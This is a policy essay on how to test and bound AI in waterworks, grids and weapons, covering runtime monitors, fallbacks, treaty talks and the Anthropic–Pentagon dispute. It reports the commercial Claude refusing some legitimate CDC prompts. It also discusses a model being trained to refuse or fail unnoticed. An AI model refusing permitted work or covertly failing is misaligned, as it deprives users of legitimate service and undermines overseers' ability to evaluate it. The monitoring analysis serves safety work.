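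### Why learned systems are harder to test

The 3/*n* bound holds only if the trials are independent, are run under the conditions the system will face, and all test the same system. Testers of AI systems can rarely be sure of any of this.

Suppose a drone's recognition software labels 3,000 test images correctly. If the images come from 30 flights, and those from the same flight share the same light, terrain and camera, the software may get all of a flight's images right or all of them wrong. In the worst case, the testers have only about 30 independent trials and can claim only that the error rate is below one in 10. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, warns of the same problem with chatbots, whose answers may share a conversation, a set of documents or a server fault.

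Reliability also depends on what people use the system for. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another, so a user's error rate would depend heavily on the mix of questions. In another study, an older LLaMA model's accuracy varied by up to 76 percentage points when researchers changed only the format of the prompt. Newer models may well be steadier, but testers still have to find out what users will ask and in what form. In a plant, the inputs also drift over time.

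Enemies make test results less reliable because they can choose the conditions the software faces. Testers may hardly notice that the software misses a camouflage pattern found in one test image out of 10,000. An enemy who finds out will paint that pattern on every truck. The measured error rate, though correct for the test images, will then no longer predict how often the software fails in the field.

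Updating a model makes earlier evidence about it less reliable. Zhao notes that researchers found large differences in behaviour between versions of ChatGPT only months apart. Under Hegseth's 30-day rule, one copy of a new model could run for at most 720 hours before the deadline, which is enough to show a failure rate below about one in 240 per hour. Running a hundred copies would lower that to one in 24,000. Littlewood and Strigini also have a formula that can be applied to a record of earlier versions that all worked well. After *n* successes out of *n*, someone who started with no opinion should put the chance of another at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten good versions in a row therefore leave a one in 12 chance that the next is a bad one.

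Engineers can supplement tests of ordinary software by examining its design. This helps less with a learned model because, as Khlaaf puts it, the design determines how the model learns, but not what it will learn. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026) concludes that the statistical basis of large language models cannot support the hard assurances that safety engineering needs. This seems too strong, since an integrity level is itself a probability and engineers already rely on failure statistics for parts such as valves. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) concludes nearly the opposite, that statistical testing is the only way to judge a system that learns from examples. However, engineers usually lack a defensible estimate of how often a learned model will fail.

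### Foundation models in safety-critical roles

AI Now directs most of its criticism at foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots and many AI agents. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Khlaaf, Myers West and Meredith Whittaker objected to using these models for military surveillance and targeting. They argued that concern about AI-assisted chemical and biological weapons was distracting from risks that commercial models already posed to civilians, as AI Now's *Researchers Sound Alarm on Dual-Use AI for Defense* recounts.

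They object partly to how these models are tested. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and nobody certifies vehicles in general. Khlaaf and Myers West think it equally mistaken to infer from a model's scores on general puzzles that it is fit for command and control. Zhao, who is friendlier to benchmarks, makes a similar distinction between a driving lesson and a driving test. An instructor picks difficult manoeuvres to expose weaknesses, while an examiner wants to know how the candidate will drive on ordinary roads. Most benchmarks resemble the lesson, so their scores are little use for predicting how often a model will fail at a particular job.

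Errors can also accumulate when one model's output feeds the next. Khlaaf and Myers West cite reports that Israeli forces used foundation models to transcribe and translate intercepted Arabic, a language the models handled poorly, to help choose targets in Gaza. Another algorithm estimated the number of civilians in an area from mobile phone signals, but did not count phones that were switched off or children who had none. If a chain has five steps that are each right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, the whole chain is right only 77% of the time, so the resulting strike decisions can be unreliable even when each model scores well.

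Khlaaf goes further in a comment on the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic and OpenAI. If Anthropic admits that its models are too unreliable for autonomous weapons, Khlaaf argues, they must be too unreliable for decision support as well, because the only difference is a person who is likely to trust the output. But this inference works only if reviewers catch almost no errors. If a reviewer catches nine in 10, the model can make 10 times as many errors for the same overall risk.

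Khlaaf also says, without giving a source, that generative AI is often only 50% accurate, and doubts that it can solve tasks outside its training data. More recent models make that doubt hard to defend. But the case for proof doesn't depend on either point, because a model can solve very hard problems and still fail at an unknown rate when it reads radio intercepts.

### The objection that nothing would pass

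Opponents reply that this standard would ban everything, including human operators, since no regulator has watched a control room operator for 3,400 years. Even civil aviation, which critics of AI often hold up as the model, does not fully meet the standard. Its software certification rules prescribe good practice but set no numerical limit on failures caused by software errors, because their drafters found no method that could show with enough confidence that software met one. Littlewood and Strigini thought this inadequate, but airliners still fly under such rules.

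One response is to narrow the operating conditions. Developers of self-driving cars define an operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which the car should work, such as motorways in clear weather. In a 2023 paper, Khlaaf proposes the same for AI in general. Narrowing the conditions does not reduce the 3,000 trials, but it makes choosing trials that represent real use far easier. It works well for a model that watches one turbine or a fixed camera over a lock gate, provided that something, perhaps a runtime monitor, detects when conditions have changed. It works badly in combat, where the enemy influences the conditions, and for a chat assistant that three million people can ask about anything.

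Engineers can also add redundancy, so that no single component has to be extremely reliable. If two systems each fail once in 1,000 demands, and fail independently, both will fail once in a million. Testers could then support a one-in-a-million claim with 3,000 trials of each. But independence is hard to achieve. In experiments where separate teams wrote versions of the same program, the versions failed together more often than chance would predict, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. Two models trained on similar data probably fail on even more of the same inputs.

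Redundancy is most convincing when the backup is simple and works differently from the main system, as a mechanical relief valve does. Under British nuclear guidelines of the early 1990s, engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. If a plant needed a failure rate of one in 10 million, separate equipment had to provide the remaining factor of 1,000.

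Formal proof works best on the ordinary software around a model. Engineers can prove that a controller never commands a chlorine dose above a fixed limit, whatever the model recommends. Such a proof covers a description of the plant, so it cannot rule out a fouled sensor. Nobody can prove that recognition software will always tell an army truck from a farmer's, because nobody can specify the difference exactly. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that proof tools had improved, but nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

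The remaining answer is to compare the AI with the people who do the job now. Littlewood and Strigini accept this for robotic surgery, where surgeons fail often enough that a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk. The comparison also keeps the number of trials manageable. If analysts mislabel one vehicle in 50, about 150 trials without an error would show that the software does better, assuming that the trials are independent and typical of the work.

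Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as a safety threshold because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. They are right that comparing error rates is not enough, since every copy of a model can make the same mistake at once, while analysts' mistakes vary. Still, it would be odd to reject software that makes the same kinds of errors as the analysts it would replace, but half as many. The comparison with people suits frequent tasks where someone has measured how well they do. It does not help with a protective relay, which acts faster than any person could, or with targeting, until the Pentagon publishes its earlier error rate.

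If none of these methods can show that a system meets its target, officials can still lower the target for its first years in service. Littlewood and Strigini accept this, provided officials present it as a political decision about acceptable risk and do not overstate the technical evidence to justify it.

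## The case for bounded use with a fallback

Officials who lack evidence about a model can restrict what it is able to do instead of waiting or accepting a lower safety target. If a model can change the chlorine dose at a waterworks only within safe limits, its mistakes cannot poison anyone as long as those limits work. Advocates of bounded use therefore demand strong evidence that the limits and the fallback work, but accept weaker evidence about the model itself before putting it into service.

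### What agencies in seven countries advise

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (December 2025) comes close to this view. Nine agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain wrote the guidance, which is voluntary. Its four principles are to understand the AI, assess whether the plant should use it, set up governance and assurance, and build in oversight and failsafes.

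Understanding the AI includes knowing which jobs it is unfit for. The agencies warn against using LLMs for safety decisions because a model could produce a plausible but false reading and an operator could act on it. They want staff to learn to check the AI against other evidence, such as a voltage reading, a separate temperature sensor or their own senses.

Under the second principle, the operator first asks whether an established, simpler technology would do the job. If not, the operator next considers the risk of data leaving the plant. Network diagrams, equipment lists and control logic stay useful to an attacker for years. Pressure and flow readings normally lose their value quickly, but a model trained on them may retain them for much longer. The agencies also warn that a foreign supplier may have to act against the operator's interests if its own government orders it to.

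Some vendors now build AI into their OT devices, and these occasionally need an internet connection. The agencies advise operators to negotiate contracts that require vendors to disclose what AI a product contains and where the model runs. Vendors should also tell customers if they discover that the AI can give improper advice. Operators should ask whether the product can work on site without constant access to the vendor's cloud, and they should be able to turn AI features off. A large utility can probably insist on such terms, but a small town's water utility may have to accept the standard contract.

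For governance, the agencies want clear roles, commitment from senior managers, regular audits and thresholds at which the plant returns to its non-AI systems. They concede that international technical standards for AI mostly suit office IT, and that AI may not meet the safety standards that plants require.

The fourth principle opens with "humans are responsible for functional safety", meaning the physical safety of the plant. Operators should log the AI's inputs and outputs under its own identity, so that investigators can tell its actions from those of staff. Their emergency plans should cover how to bypass or replace it. The agencies also want operators to compare how often false alarms and real faults occur. Suppose a pump develops a fault on one day in 1,000, and a model catches nearly every fault but also raises a false alarm on one day in 100. Over 1,000 days the crew will get about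 10 false alarms and one real one, and may well be ignoring alarms by the time the real one comes.

The guidance contains few numbers, so an operator can follow all four principles and still set the threshold for abandoning the AI at a point the plant never reaches. The agencies leave this choice to operators, who know their plants best but also bear the cost of being cautious.

### From shadow to limited authority

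A cautious operator can give a model power over a live plant in three stages, known as shadow, advisory and limited-authority use.

In shadow running, a log records the model's proposals while staff run the plant as before. A chlorine model that proposes a dose every minute will make over 500,000 proposals in a year. But proposals made during the same storm resemble each other, and the year may include only a dozen storms, so the log is much better evidence about ordinary days than about storms. Shadow running also leaves some disagreements between the model and the operator unresolved, because the plant uses the operator's dose and nobody sees what the model's dose would have done.

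Once the model becomes an adviser, its proposals appear on the operator's screen, and the operator accepts or rejects each one. Engineers can now see what happens when operators follow the advice, and they can use the rejected proposals to find where the model may be weak. This evidence is less useful if operators approve proposals without checking them.

With limited authority, the model acts by itself within a small range, such as 10% either side of the dose the existing controller would choose. If it does well, engineers widen the range. They should write down what counts as doing well before the trial starts, because a manager who has already paid for a model has a strong incentive to give it more authority.

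The stages also affect how the plant connects to the AI. The agencies prefer that a plant push data out to the AI instead of giving the AI a standing connection into the OT network. Some plants enforce this with a device that can only send on the plant's side and only receive on the other, so an intruder who takes over the AI cannot use it to reach the plant. A one-way link works for shadow and advisory use because a person applies any advice at the controls.

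A model that adjusts a pump itself must be able to send it commands. The operator can run the model inside the plant, but this suits small predictive models better than the largest ones, which mostly run in their suppliers' data centres. If the model runs outside the plant, the operator must open a return path into it, and should restrict that path to a few simple commands, such as a number for the dose, and check each one before it reaches the pump.

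### The runtime monitor

A runtime monitor is a simple, separately verified component that makes this check. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Lui Sha (2008) explains the idea with a hospital pump that lets patients give themselves morphine. Sha points out that nobody can verify a patient, so the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does.

Sha's Simplex architecture treats complicated software the same way. It combines a complex controller that nobody can fully verify, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a monitor. It works as follows:

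1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state the system would be in if it carried out the command.
3. If the simple controller could still keep the system stable from that state, the command goes through.
4. If not, the monitor rejects the command, and the simple controller can take over.

The monitor only has to establish that the system could recover if a command were wrong, which is usually much easier than establishing that the command is right. Sha's real example is the Boeing 777. Its normal control software is complex and gives optimised control in a wide range of conditions. Its secondary controller is based on the control laws of the older 747, which had been in use for over 25 years when Sha wrote. Under the normal software, the aircraft should stay within the range where the secondary controller could keep it stable.

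Engineers still have to prove that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the monitor or the simple controller. They also have to prove that the simple controller will always run in time and will work correctly despite every fault they have planned for.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin et al., 2026) applies Simplex to systems that contain foundation models. It separates a model's capability from its authority, so a very capable model may have little power to act. It also distinguishes shielding, in which the monitor changes or refuses one action, from switching, in which the monitor hands control to the safe controller.

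A waterworks could use both shielding and a fallback. In this invented example, the water leaving the works must contain no more than 4 milligrams of chlorine per litre. Every minute, the model proposes a dose based on the water's flow, temperature and organic matter. A verified limiter provides the shielding by reducing any dose above 5 milligrams per litre to 5. It also monitors a chlorine sensor at the outlet and switches to a fixed controller if the level gets too high.

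The engineers have to choose the level at which it switches. They have established that, with the dose at its cap, chlorine at the outlet rises by at most 0.05 milligrams per litre each minute. It can go on rising at that rate for 20 minutes after the switch, because overdosed water is still in the tank. The limiter must therefore switch at

4 − (0.05 × 20) = 3 milligrams per litre.

Suppose a fault makes the model start proposing 9 milligrams at 10:01.

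| Time | Dose the model proposes (mg per litre) | Chlorine at the outlet (mg per litre) | What the limiter does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 2.5 | 1.5 | Passes the dose on |
| 10:01 | 9 | 1.5 | Clips the dose to 5 |
| 10:31 | 9 | 3.0 | Hands over to the fixed controller |
| 10:51 | Ignored | 4.0 at most | Keeps the fixed controller in charge |

The fixed controller sets the dose in proportion to the flow of water, as the works did before it had a model. Water with too little chlorine can carry disease, so the limiter cannot just stop the pump, and the engineers also need a lower threshold. They would probably add a rule to hand over to the fixed controller sooner, for instance after the limiter clips five doses in a row.

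This limiter needs only one number, but a car has to avoid other cars, whose movements are uncertain. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes a monitor that computes every position its car and an opponent's car could reach, and takes control from the AI if the two sets overlap. It identifies the switching logic as the main difficulty in a Simplex design, because switching too late allows an accident and switching too early loses most of the benefit of the AI. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) write that this loss can last, because in the traditional design the simple controller never gives control back. They developed a way to return control to the AI and retrain it after its error.

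The model's reliability still matters when a limiter is in place. The automatic shut-off in the earlier chlorine example, which failed once in 2,000 demands, was good enough only because an overdose would otherwise have happened once in 10 years. If a model attempts a dangerous overdose every week, the same shut-off will let one through about every 38 years. To meet the target of one poisoning in 20,000 years, the shut-off could fail only once in about a million demands, which is 10 times stricter than the limit of SIL 4. Operators therefore need to know how often the model reaches its limits, which they can measure in shadow. Three years without an attempt would show, with 95% confidence, that attempts happen less than about once a year, provided those years are typical.

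The monitor also needs accurate information about the plant. Zheng and colleagues warn that a system can reason flawlessly from a wrong model of the world, for example one that leaves out a pedestrian. If dirt on the chlorine sensor makes it read 1.5 when the true level is 5, the limiter will not act. A second sensor of a different kind, which the model does not use, would reduce this risk.

Bounded use suits AI that produces numbers with a known safe range, such as a dose, because a short program can check them. No short program can check whether an LLM has summarised a maintenance history correctly or whether a building is a barracks. For outputs like these, the only available bound may be a person who approves each one.

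### AI pilots with a person aboard

The US Air Force has bounded AI in a similar way to test it in flight. AI agents can fly the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16, while safety pilots in the cockpit have an independent means of disengaging the AI. In 2023 it flew mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. The tests progressed from defensive manoeuvres to nose-to-nose passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*). The safety pilots never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights.

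The limits made development faster. Over 21 flights, the team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory credited the aircraft's safety trip system, which let engineers update an agent from flight data and fly it again within hours without raising safety problems. The manager of the dogfighting programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, said the aircraft's latest upgrade had brought full-scale flight tests of AI forward by at least a year. Both were describing their own programme, but the explanation is plausible, because engineers can test an agent they are unsure of much sooner if a pilot can switch it off.

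Flying also gave the team evidence that a simulator could not. DARPA (2023) reported that the live flights differed in some ways from the simulations, though without major problems. This supports the argument for getting AI out of the laboratory early, but nobody had to rely on the AI on these flights.

The flights established much less about how reliable the AI was. Even if no pilot had to take over on any of the 21 flights and the software never changed, the 3/*n* rule would show only that a pilot would have to take over on fewer than one flight in seven. Officials also declined to say how often the AI had won, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI flown fighter jet* (2024). They said they aimed to show that they could test such agents safely.

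The tests have since grown. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent was flying an F-16 converted from the ordinary fleet, with a person supervising. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that by August, agents on the X-62A had intercepted airborne targets 27 times in eight flights.

Software can do part of the safety pilot's job. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives Auto GCAS as an example of a backup controller. It is designed to avoid crashes into the ground by taking over with a predefined roll and pull. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes simulations in which neural networks flew groups of F-16s. The networks sometimes gave unsafe commands, but checks during the flight provably prevented collisions.

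A safe fallback is harder to find in combat, because a manoeuvre that is safe over California may not be safe over enemy air defences. A drone that breaks off and flies home may be shot down or leave the crewed jet beside it without support. Limits on where the drone may fly and when it may release a weapon still reduce the harm it can do to others. The armed forces have good reason to adopt bounded testing even where they cannot find a safe fallback for battle.

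### Whether the fallback would work

The waterworks can hand over to a simple controller that costs little to keep. In a larger system, the fallback is often the people in a control room. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to gradually displace human labour in critical infrastructure, which would leave fewer opportunities to intervene or reverse course. Their study, published on 3 December 2026, gives further reasons why a fallback could fail when a country most needs it.

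The grid increasingly uses AI, which itself depends on data centres, electricity, water and telecommunications. CSIS's *AI for the Grid* lists faster restoration of service after an outage as a benefit of AI. But if the tool for planning the restoration runs in a distant data centre, the blackout may also cut the connection to it, and engineers would then have to restart the grid without the tool they normally use.

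AI also puts new strain on the grid. *From Barrier to Bridge* (Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single campus for training AI models can draw as much power as a mid-sized city, and that its demand can swing by hundreds of megawatts within seconds. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) warns that trouble in data centres could set off failures in other critical systems. The policy group ARI (2026) wants the government to designate the AI sector as critical infrastructure. That could improve the sector's protection, but a utility would still need to be able to operate without AI.

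Staff who rarely run a plant by hand lose the ability to do it, and the industry coalition's survey figure on manual operations suggests that many organisations already have too little of this skill. Written instructions are a poor substitute for practice. *Blaming AI for Outages Overlooks the People Who Restore Service* (McCoy, 2026) notes that an experienced employee may have quietly corrected a faulty procedure for years. McCoy cites a survey by the Uptime Institute, which studies data centres. Nearly 40% of the organisations surveyed had suffered a major outage from human error within three years, and in 85% of those cases staff had not followed the procedure or the procedure was flawed.

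These figures also support the case for AI, since automation might prevent some of those errors. But they weaken the case for relying on an untested manual fallback, because operators who have not followed a procedure for two years are likely to discover its faults during an emergency.

Staff must also notice when they need the fallback. The 2003 blackout in northeastern North America affected 50 million people and cost about $6 billion, according to the Atlantic Council's *Is grid resilience possible in the hyperscale era?*. It spread partly because alarm software at an Ohio utility had stopped working and the operators did not know for over an hour. That software was not AI, but an AI model that fails silently would cause the same problem. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, argues that industrial firms are adopting AI faster than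 they are learning to monitor its effects on security. Lee runs Dragos, which sells industrial security, and so has an interest in that conclusion.

Operators that share an AI supplier may all need their fallbacks on the same day. Suppose 50 utilities each lose their AI tool on one day in 100. If they use different suppliers and the failures are independent, on average one utility loses its tool every two days, and its neighbours can lend it staff. If they all use one supplier whose service fails equally often, they lose the tool on the same day and have no staff to lend each other. A supplier can cause the same problem by withdrawing or restricting a model.

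Pendleton and colleagues warned of concentration in cloud computing in 2024 and see the same concentration in AI. They believe several large cloud outages have since proved them right. In *Wake up! America’s infrastructure is melting*, Marcus (2026) lists more disruption in November 2026: a nationwide halt to flights, a separate outage at United Airlines and about 24 hours without Microsoft Outlook. An attack through a single software supplier, Optimizely, also reportedly compromised the websites of 178 organisations.

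Marcus suspects that AI was partly responsible for the month's troubles. McCoy replies that the flight and banking outages appeared to have different causes. Neither writer shows that an AI model brought down a critical system. The Optimizely attack is better evidence about shared suppliers than about AI, and it affected websites, which are far easier to do without than a water supply.

### What it costs to keep a fallback

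Pendleton and colleagues want governments and companies to act now to apply established practices for making new technology resilient. They argue that reversing course will be difficult and prohibitively expensive once AI is embedded in infrastructure. They also think the current boom in AI investment can cover the cost of resilience.

The argument about timing is convincing. A utility that still employs experienced operators can keep them in practice fairly cheaply, but one that has let them go must recruit and train replacements. The argument about money is weaker, because most of the investment goes to AI companies and data centres while the utility pays for its own fallback. Someone would have to move the money to utilities through prices, subsidies or regulation.

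The cost of a fallback depends mainly on what it has to do. A waterworks that runs without its model for one day a month loses about 3% of the model's savings and pays for supervising the exercise. Keeping enough staff to run a whole grid by hand for weeks could use up most of the labour savings that justified buying the AI. A second supplier requires another round of integration and testing, and its model may share faults with the first.

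Some measures are cheaper. McCoy suggests having a colleague learn from the experienced employee before the company automates the work, then testing the revised instructions on a past case that went wrong. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, an industry report based on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration, including stronger basic cybersecurity. It also calls for making the ability to keep operating through an attack a central aim of American policy on AI security.

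Regular exercises without the AI would also give operators evidence they now mostly lack. An operator could switch the model off on a quiet day, then during a busy week, and record how long staff kept the service running and what went wrong. Until staff have kept the service running without the AI under realistic conditions, the operator should treat the plant as dependent on it and ask for the evidence that such dependence requires.

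## The case for ruling some uses out, and who may set the limits

Some people want to bar certain uses of AI however fast rivals adopt them, partly because no fallback can undo a strike on the wrong person. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, and more than 120 states want a treaty on autonomous weapons. Anthropic has refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. These objectors have different reasons, so the same evidence would not satisfy them all.

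### "Not yet" and "never"

Anthropic objects to using today's AI models in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that frontier models are not yet reliable enough to power them. He offered to help the Pentagon make them more reliable, and said that it had not accepted. This is a "not yet" argument, because good enough test results would answer most of it, although Amodei also wants oversight and guardrails that do not exist today. The cybersecurity agencies' advice to keep LLMs away from safety decisions in plants is also a "not yet" argument.

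In its 2021 position on autonomous weapons, the ICRC wants to ban those whose effects their users cannot adequately understand, predict and explain. Engineers could in principle meet that objection by building more predictable weapons. The ICRC also wants to ban the use of autonomous weapons against people, regardless of how well the weapons perform in tests. It would allow other autonomous weapons within limits on their targets, area and duration, provided that a person can step in.

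The case for ruling some uses out is partly legal. Attackers must distinguish civilians from fighters, spare anyone who is surrendering or wounded, and call off an attack that would do excessive harm to civilians. The ICRC holds that these duties fall on people, who must judge each case in its context and cannot hand that judgement to software. Someone must also answer for unlawful killings. If an autonomous drone kills a farmer, it is hard to blame the commander, who did not choose the target, or the programmer, who knew nothing about the place. Better testing makes it even harder to assign blame, because a commander who launches a thoroughly tested weapon has less to answer for. The ICRC also objects on moral grounds to letting sensors and software determine who dies.

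Critics can reply that armies already accept some deaths for which nobody is to blame, such as those caused by a malfunctioning guided missile. If tests showed that an autonomous drone killed half as many civilians per strike as human crews do, supporters of "not yet" should drop their objection, while supporters of "never" would have to accept more civilian deaths per strike to preserve human responsibility. They might answer that weapons without operators make strikes cheaper and therefore more common. With half as many deaths per strike but three times as many strikes, total deaths would rise by 50%. Nobody knows what the real figures would be, so the expected death toll is a weak basis for a permanent ban, but the argument from responsibility does not depend on it.

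Testing cannot resolve Anthropic's objection to mass domestic surveillance either. Amodei notes that the government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. A more accurate model would do this better, which strengthens the objection. To the extent that such surveillance is legal, Amodei thinks this is only because the law has not caught up with AI. New legislation might therefore resolve the objection.

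### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN for 13 years. On 21 November 2026, governments at an arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to draft the text, but the governments did not decide whether it will be legally binding. In 2023, the ICRC's president and the UN secretary-general had called for a binding treaty by 2026.

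The United States proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Austria is among the states leading the push for a treaty. China has expressed support for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, but its 2022 proposal defined the unacceptable ones so narrowly that it covered only weapons few armies would want. Among other things, nobody could stop these weapons once they had started, and they would learn by themselves in ways that exceeded human expectations.

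The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus, so either the United States or Russia can block a treaty there. Other states could negotiate one elsewhere, as they did for landmines, but the countries most likely to build autonomous weapons would probably stay out. Inspectors would also struggle to verify a ban, because a software change can remove the step where a drone waits for approval.

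Rivals sometimes agree on limits to military AI. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not agree to inspections or give up anything their armed forces were known to want. Without a treaty, the limits on autonomous weapons come from national law, armed forces' own policies and their contracts with suppliers.

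### The terms each side wanted

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. As Judge Rita Lin recounts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic gave military users looser terms than it gave commercial customers, such as permission for offensive cyber operations. But the terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare".

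In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's staff-wide AI platform. The Pentagon wanted a clause letting it and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. In his January strategy, Hegseth then ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract. American law does not ban autonomous weapons, which the Pentagon governs through its own directive, so Hegseth's clause would allow a use that Anthropic's restrictions prohibited.

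Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft terms for three months. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called the company's concerns "understandable" and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. Or it might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February and pointed out that the Pentagon was treating Claude as a danger in one threat and as essential in the other.

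### The sanctions

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred any company that did business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and the Pentagon told its offices to remove Claude within 180 days. Yet on 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing "I think we are very close here."

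The United States attacked Iran the day after the announcements, so the Pentagon was changing suppliers during a war. Replacing one supplier took more than six months, even with orders from the president. On 1 May the Pentagon increased the number of AI vendors on its most highly classified networks from one to eight. Constantin (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* that 90% of the classified AI workload had left Anthropic by 10 September. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon was on course to move the rest by October.

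### The government's case

The government argues first that elected officials should set the limits. Voters elect a president to command the armed forces and a Congress to decide what those forces may lawfully do. If Americans want to prohibit autonomous weapons, they can elect people who will. A company that keeps its own list of forbidden uses isn't accountable to voters, and the next company might choose limits that Anthropic's supporters would hate, such as refusing to help defend a particular ally. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

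Thayer (2026) makes a milder version of the argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty for commanders if it reserves control over lawful military uses.

This uncertainty is a problem because Anthropic's terms do not clearly cover some cases. Amodei supports partly autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine and objects to systems that take people "out of the loop entirely". A system in which an officer approves 100 targets at a few seconds each falls somewhere in between. If the company and the Pentagon disagreed about such a case during a campaign, commanders would not know whether they could keep using the software. Michael told the court that, at a meeting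 in December, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to ask for an exception.

The second argument is that no supplier should be able to switch off a system that troops depend on. In his memorandum justifying the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Media reports linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael thought the executive's questioning raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software.

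Even if Anthropic has no off switch, it trains every new version and could teach one to refuse or fail in ways that testers would miss. Fortune (2026) reported that Justice Department lawyers in July described AI models as "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon has trouble evaluating them. Buyers who cannot fully inspect a product have to trust its maker, and officials said they no longer trusted Anthropic.

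This worry has some support. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that anyone at the agency suspected malice. Still, safeguards that a company designs for the public can get in the way of legitimate government work.

### The company's case

Anthropic accepts that the Pentagon makes military decisions. Amodei wrote that the company had never objected to a particular operation or tried to limit Claude's use "in an ad hoc manner". Before the sanctions, he also told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation Michael cited. The two restrictions had been in the terms all along, and the Pentagon had not treated them as a security risk. Anthropic offered several times to help move the work to another supplier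 if the Pentagon preferred one.

Amodei told Michael that Anthropic based its proposed limits on knowledge of how the models behave and fail, and was not second-guessing the military's expertise. On this view, Anthropic was like a crane maker stating a maximum load. The maker knows the product's weaknesses best and should not sell it for a job it cannot do safely. The comparison fits autonomous weapons better than surveillance, because Anthropic objected to surveillance mainly on principle.

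The company also denied that it could switch Claude off, and the government offered no evidence to rebut this. Once Claude is on a military network, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or see what users ask it. The model changes only when Anthropic trains a new version, which the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test before anyone uses it in operations. Michael warned the court on 17 March that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation, but Michael's next declaration, a week later, raised only the risk from new versions.

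The sanctions on Anthropic may also make other suppliers less candid with the Pentagon, which needs them to disclose their models' weaknesses. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 employees of AI companies warned that the sanctions could discourage professional debate about the technology's risks. Suppliers may describe a weakness less frankly or leave it for testers to find.

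The argument that elected officials should set the limits is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, which Anthropic never disputed, but a much weaker reason to stop a defence contractor from using Claude for its payroll. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from all business with Anthropic.

### Two courts, two definitions of risk

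Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so on 9 March the company sued in two courts.

| | District court in San Francisco | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, enacted in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may "manipulate" a product to deny its function |
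| Interim ruling | Blocked the sanctions on 26 March | Left the designation in force on 8 April |
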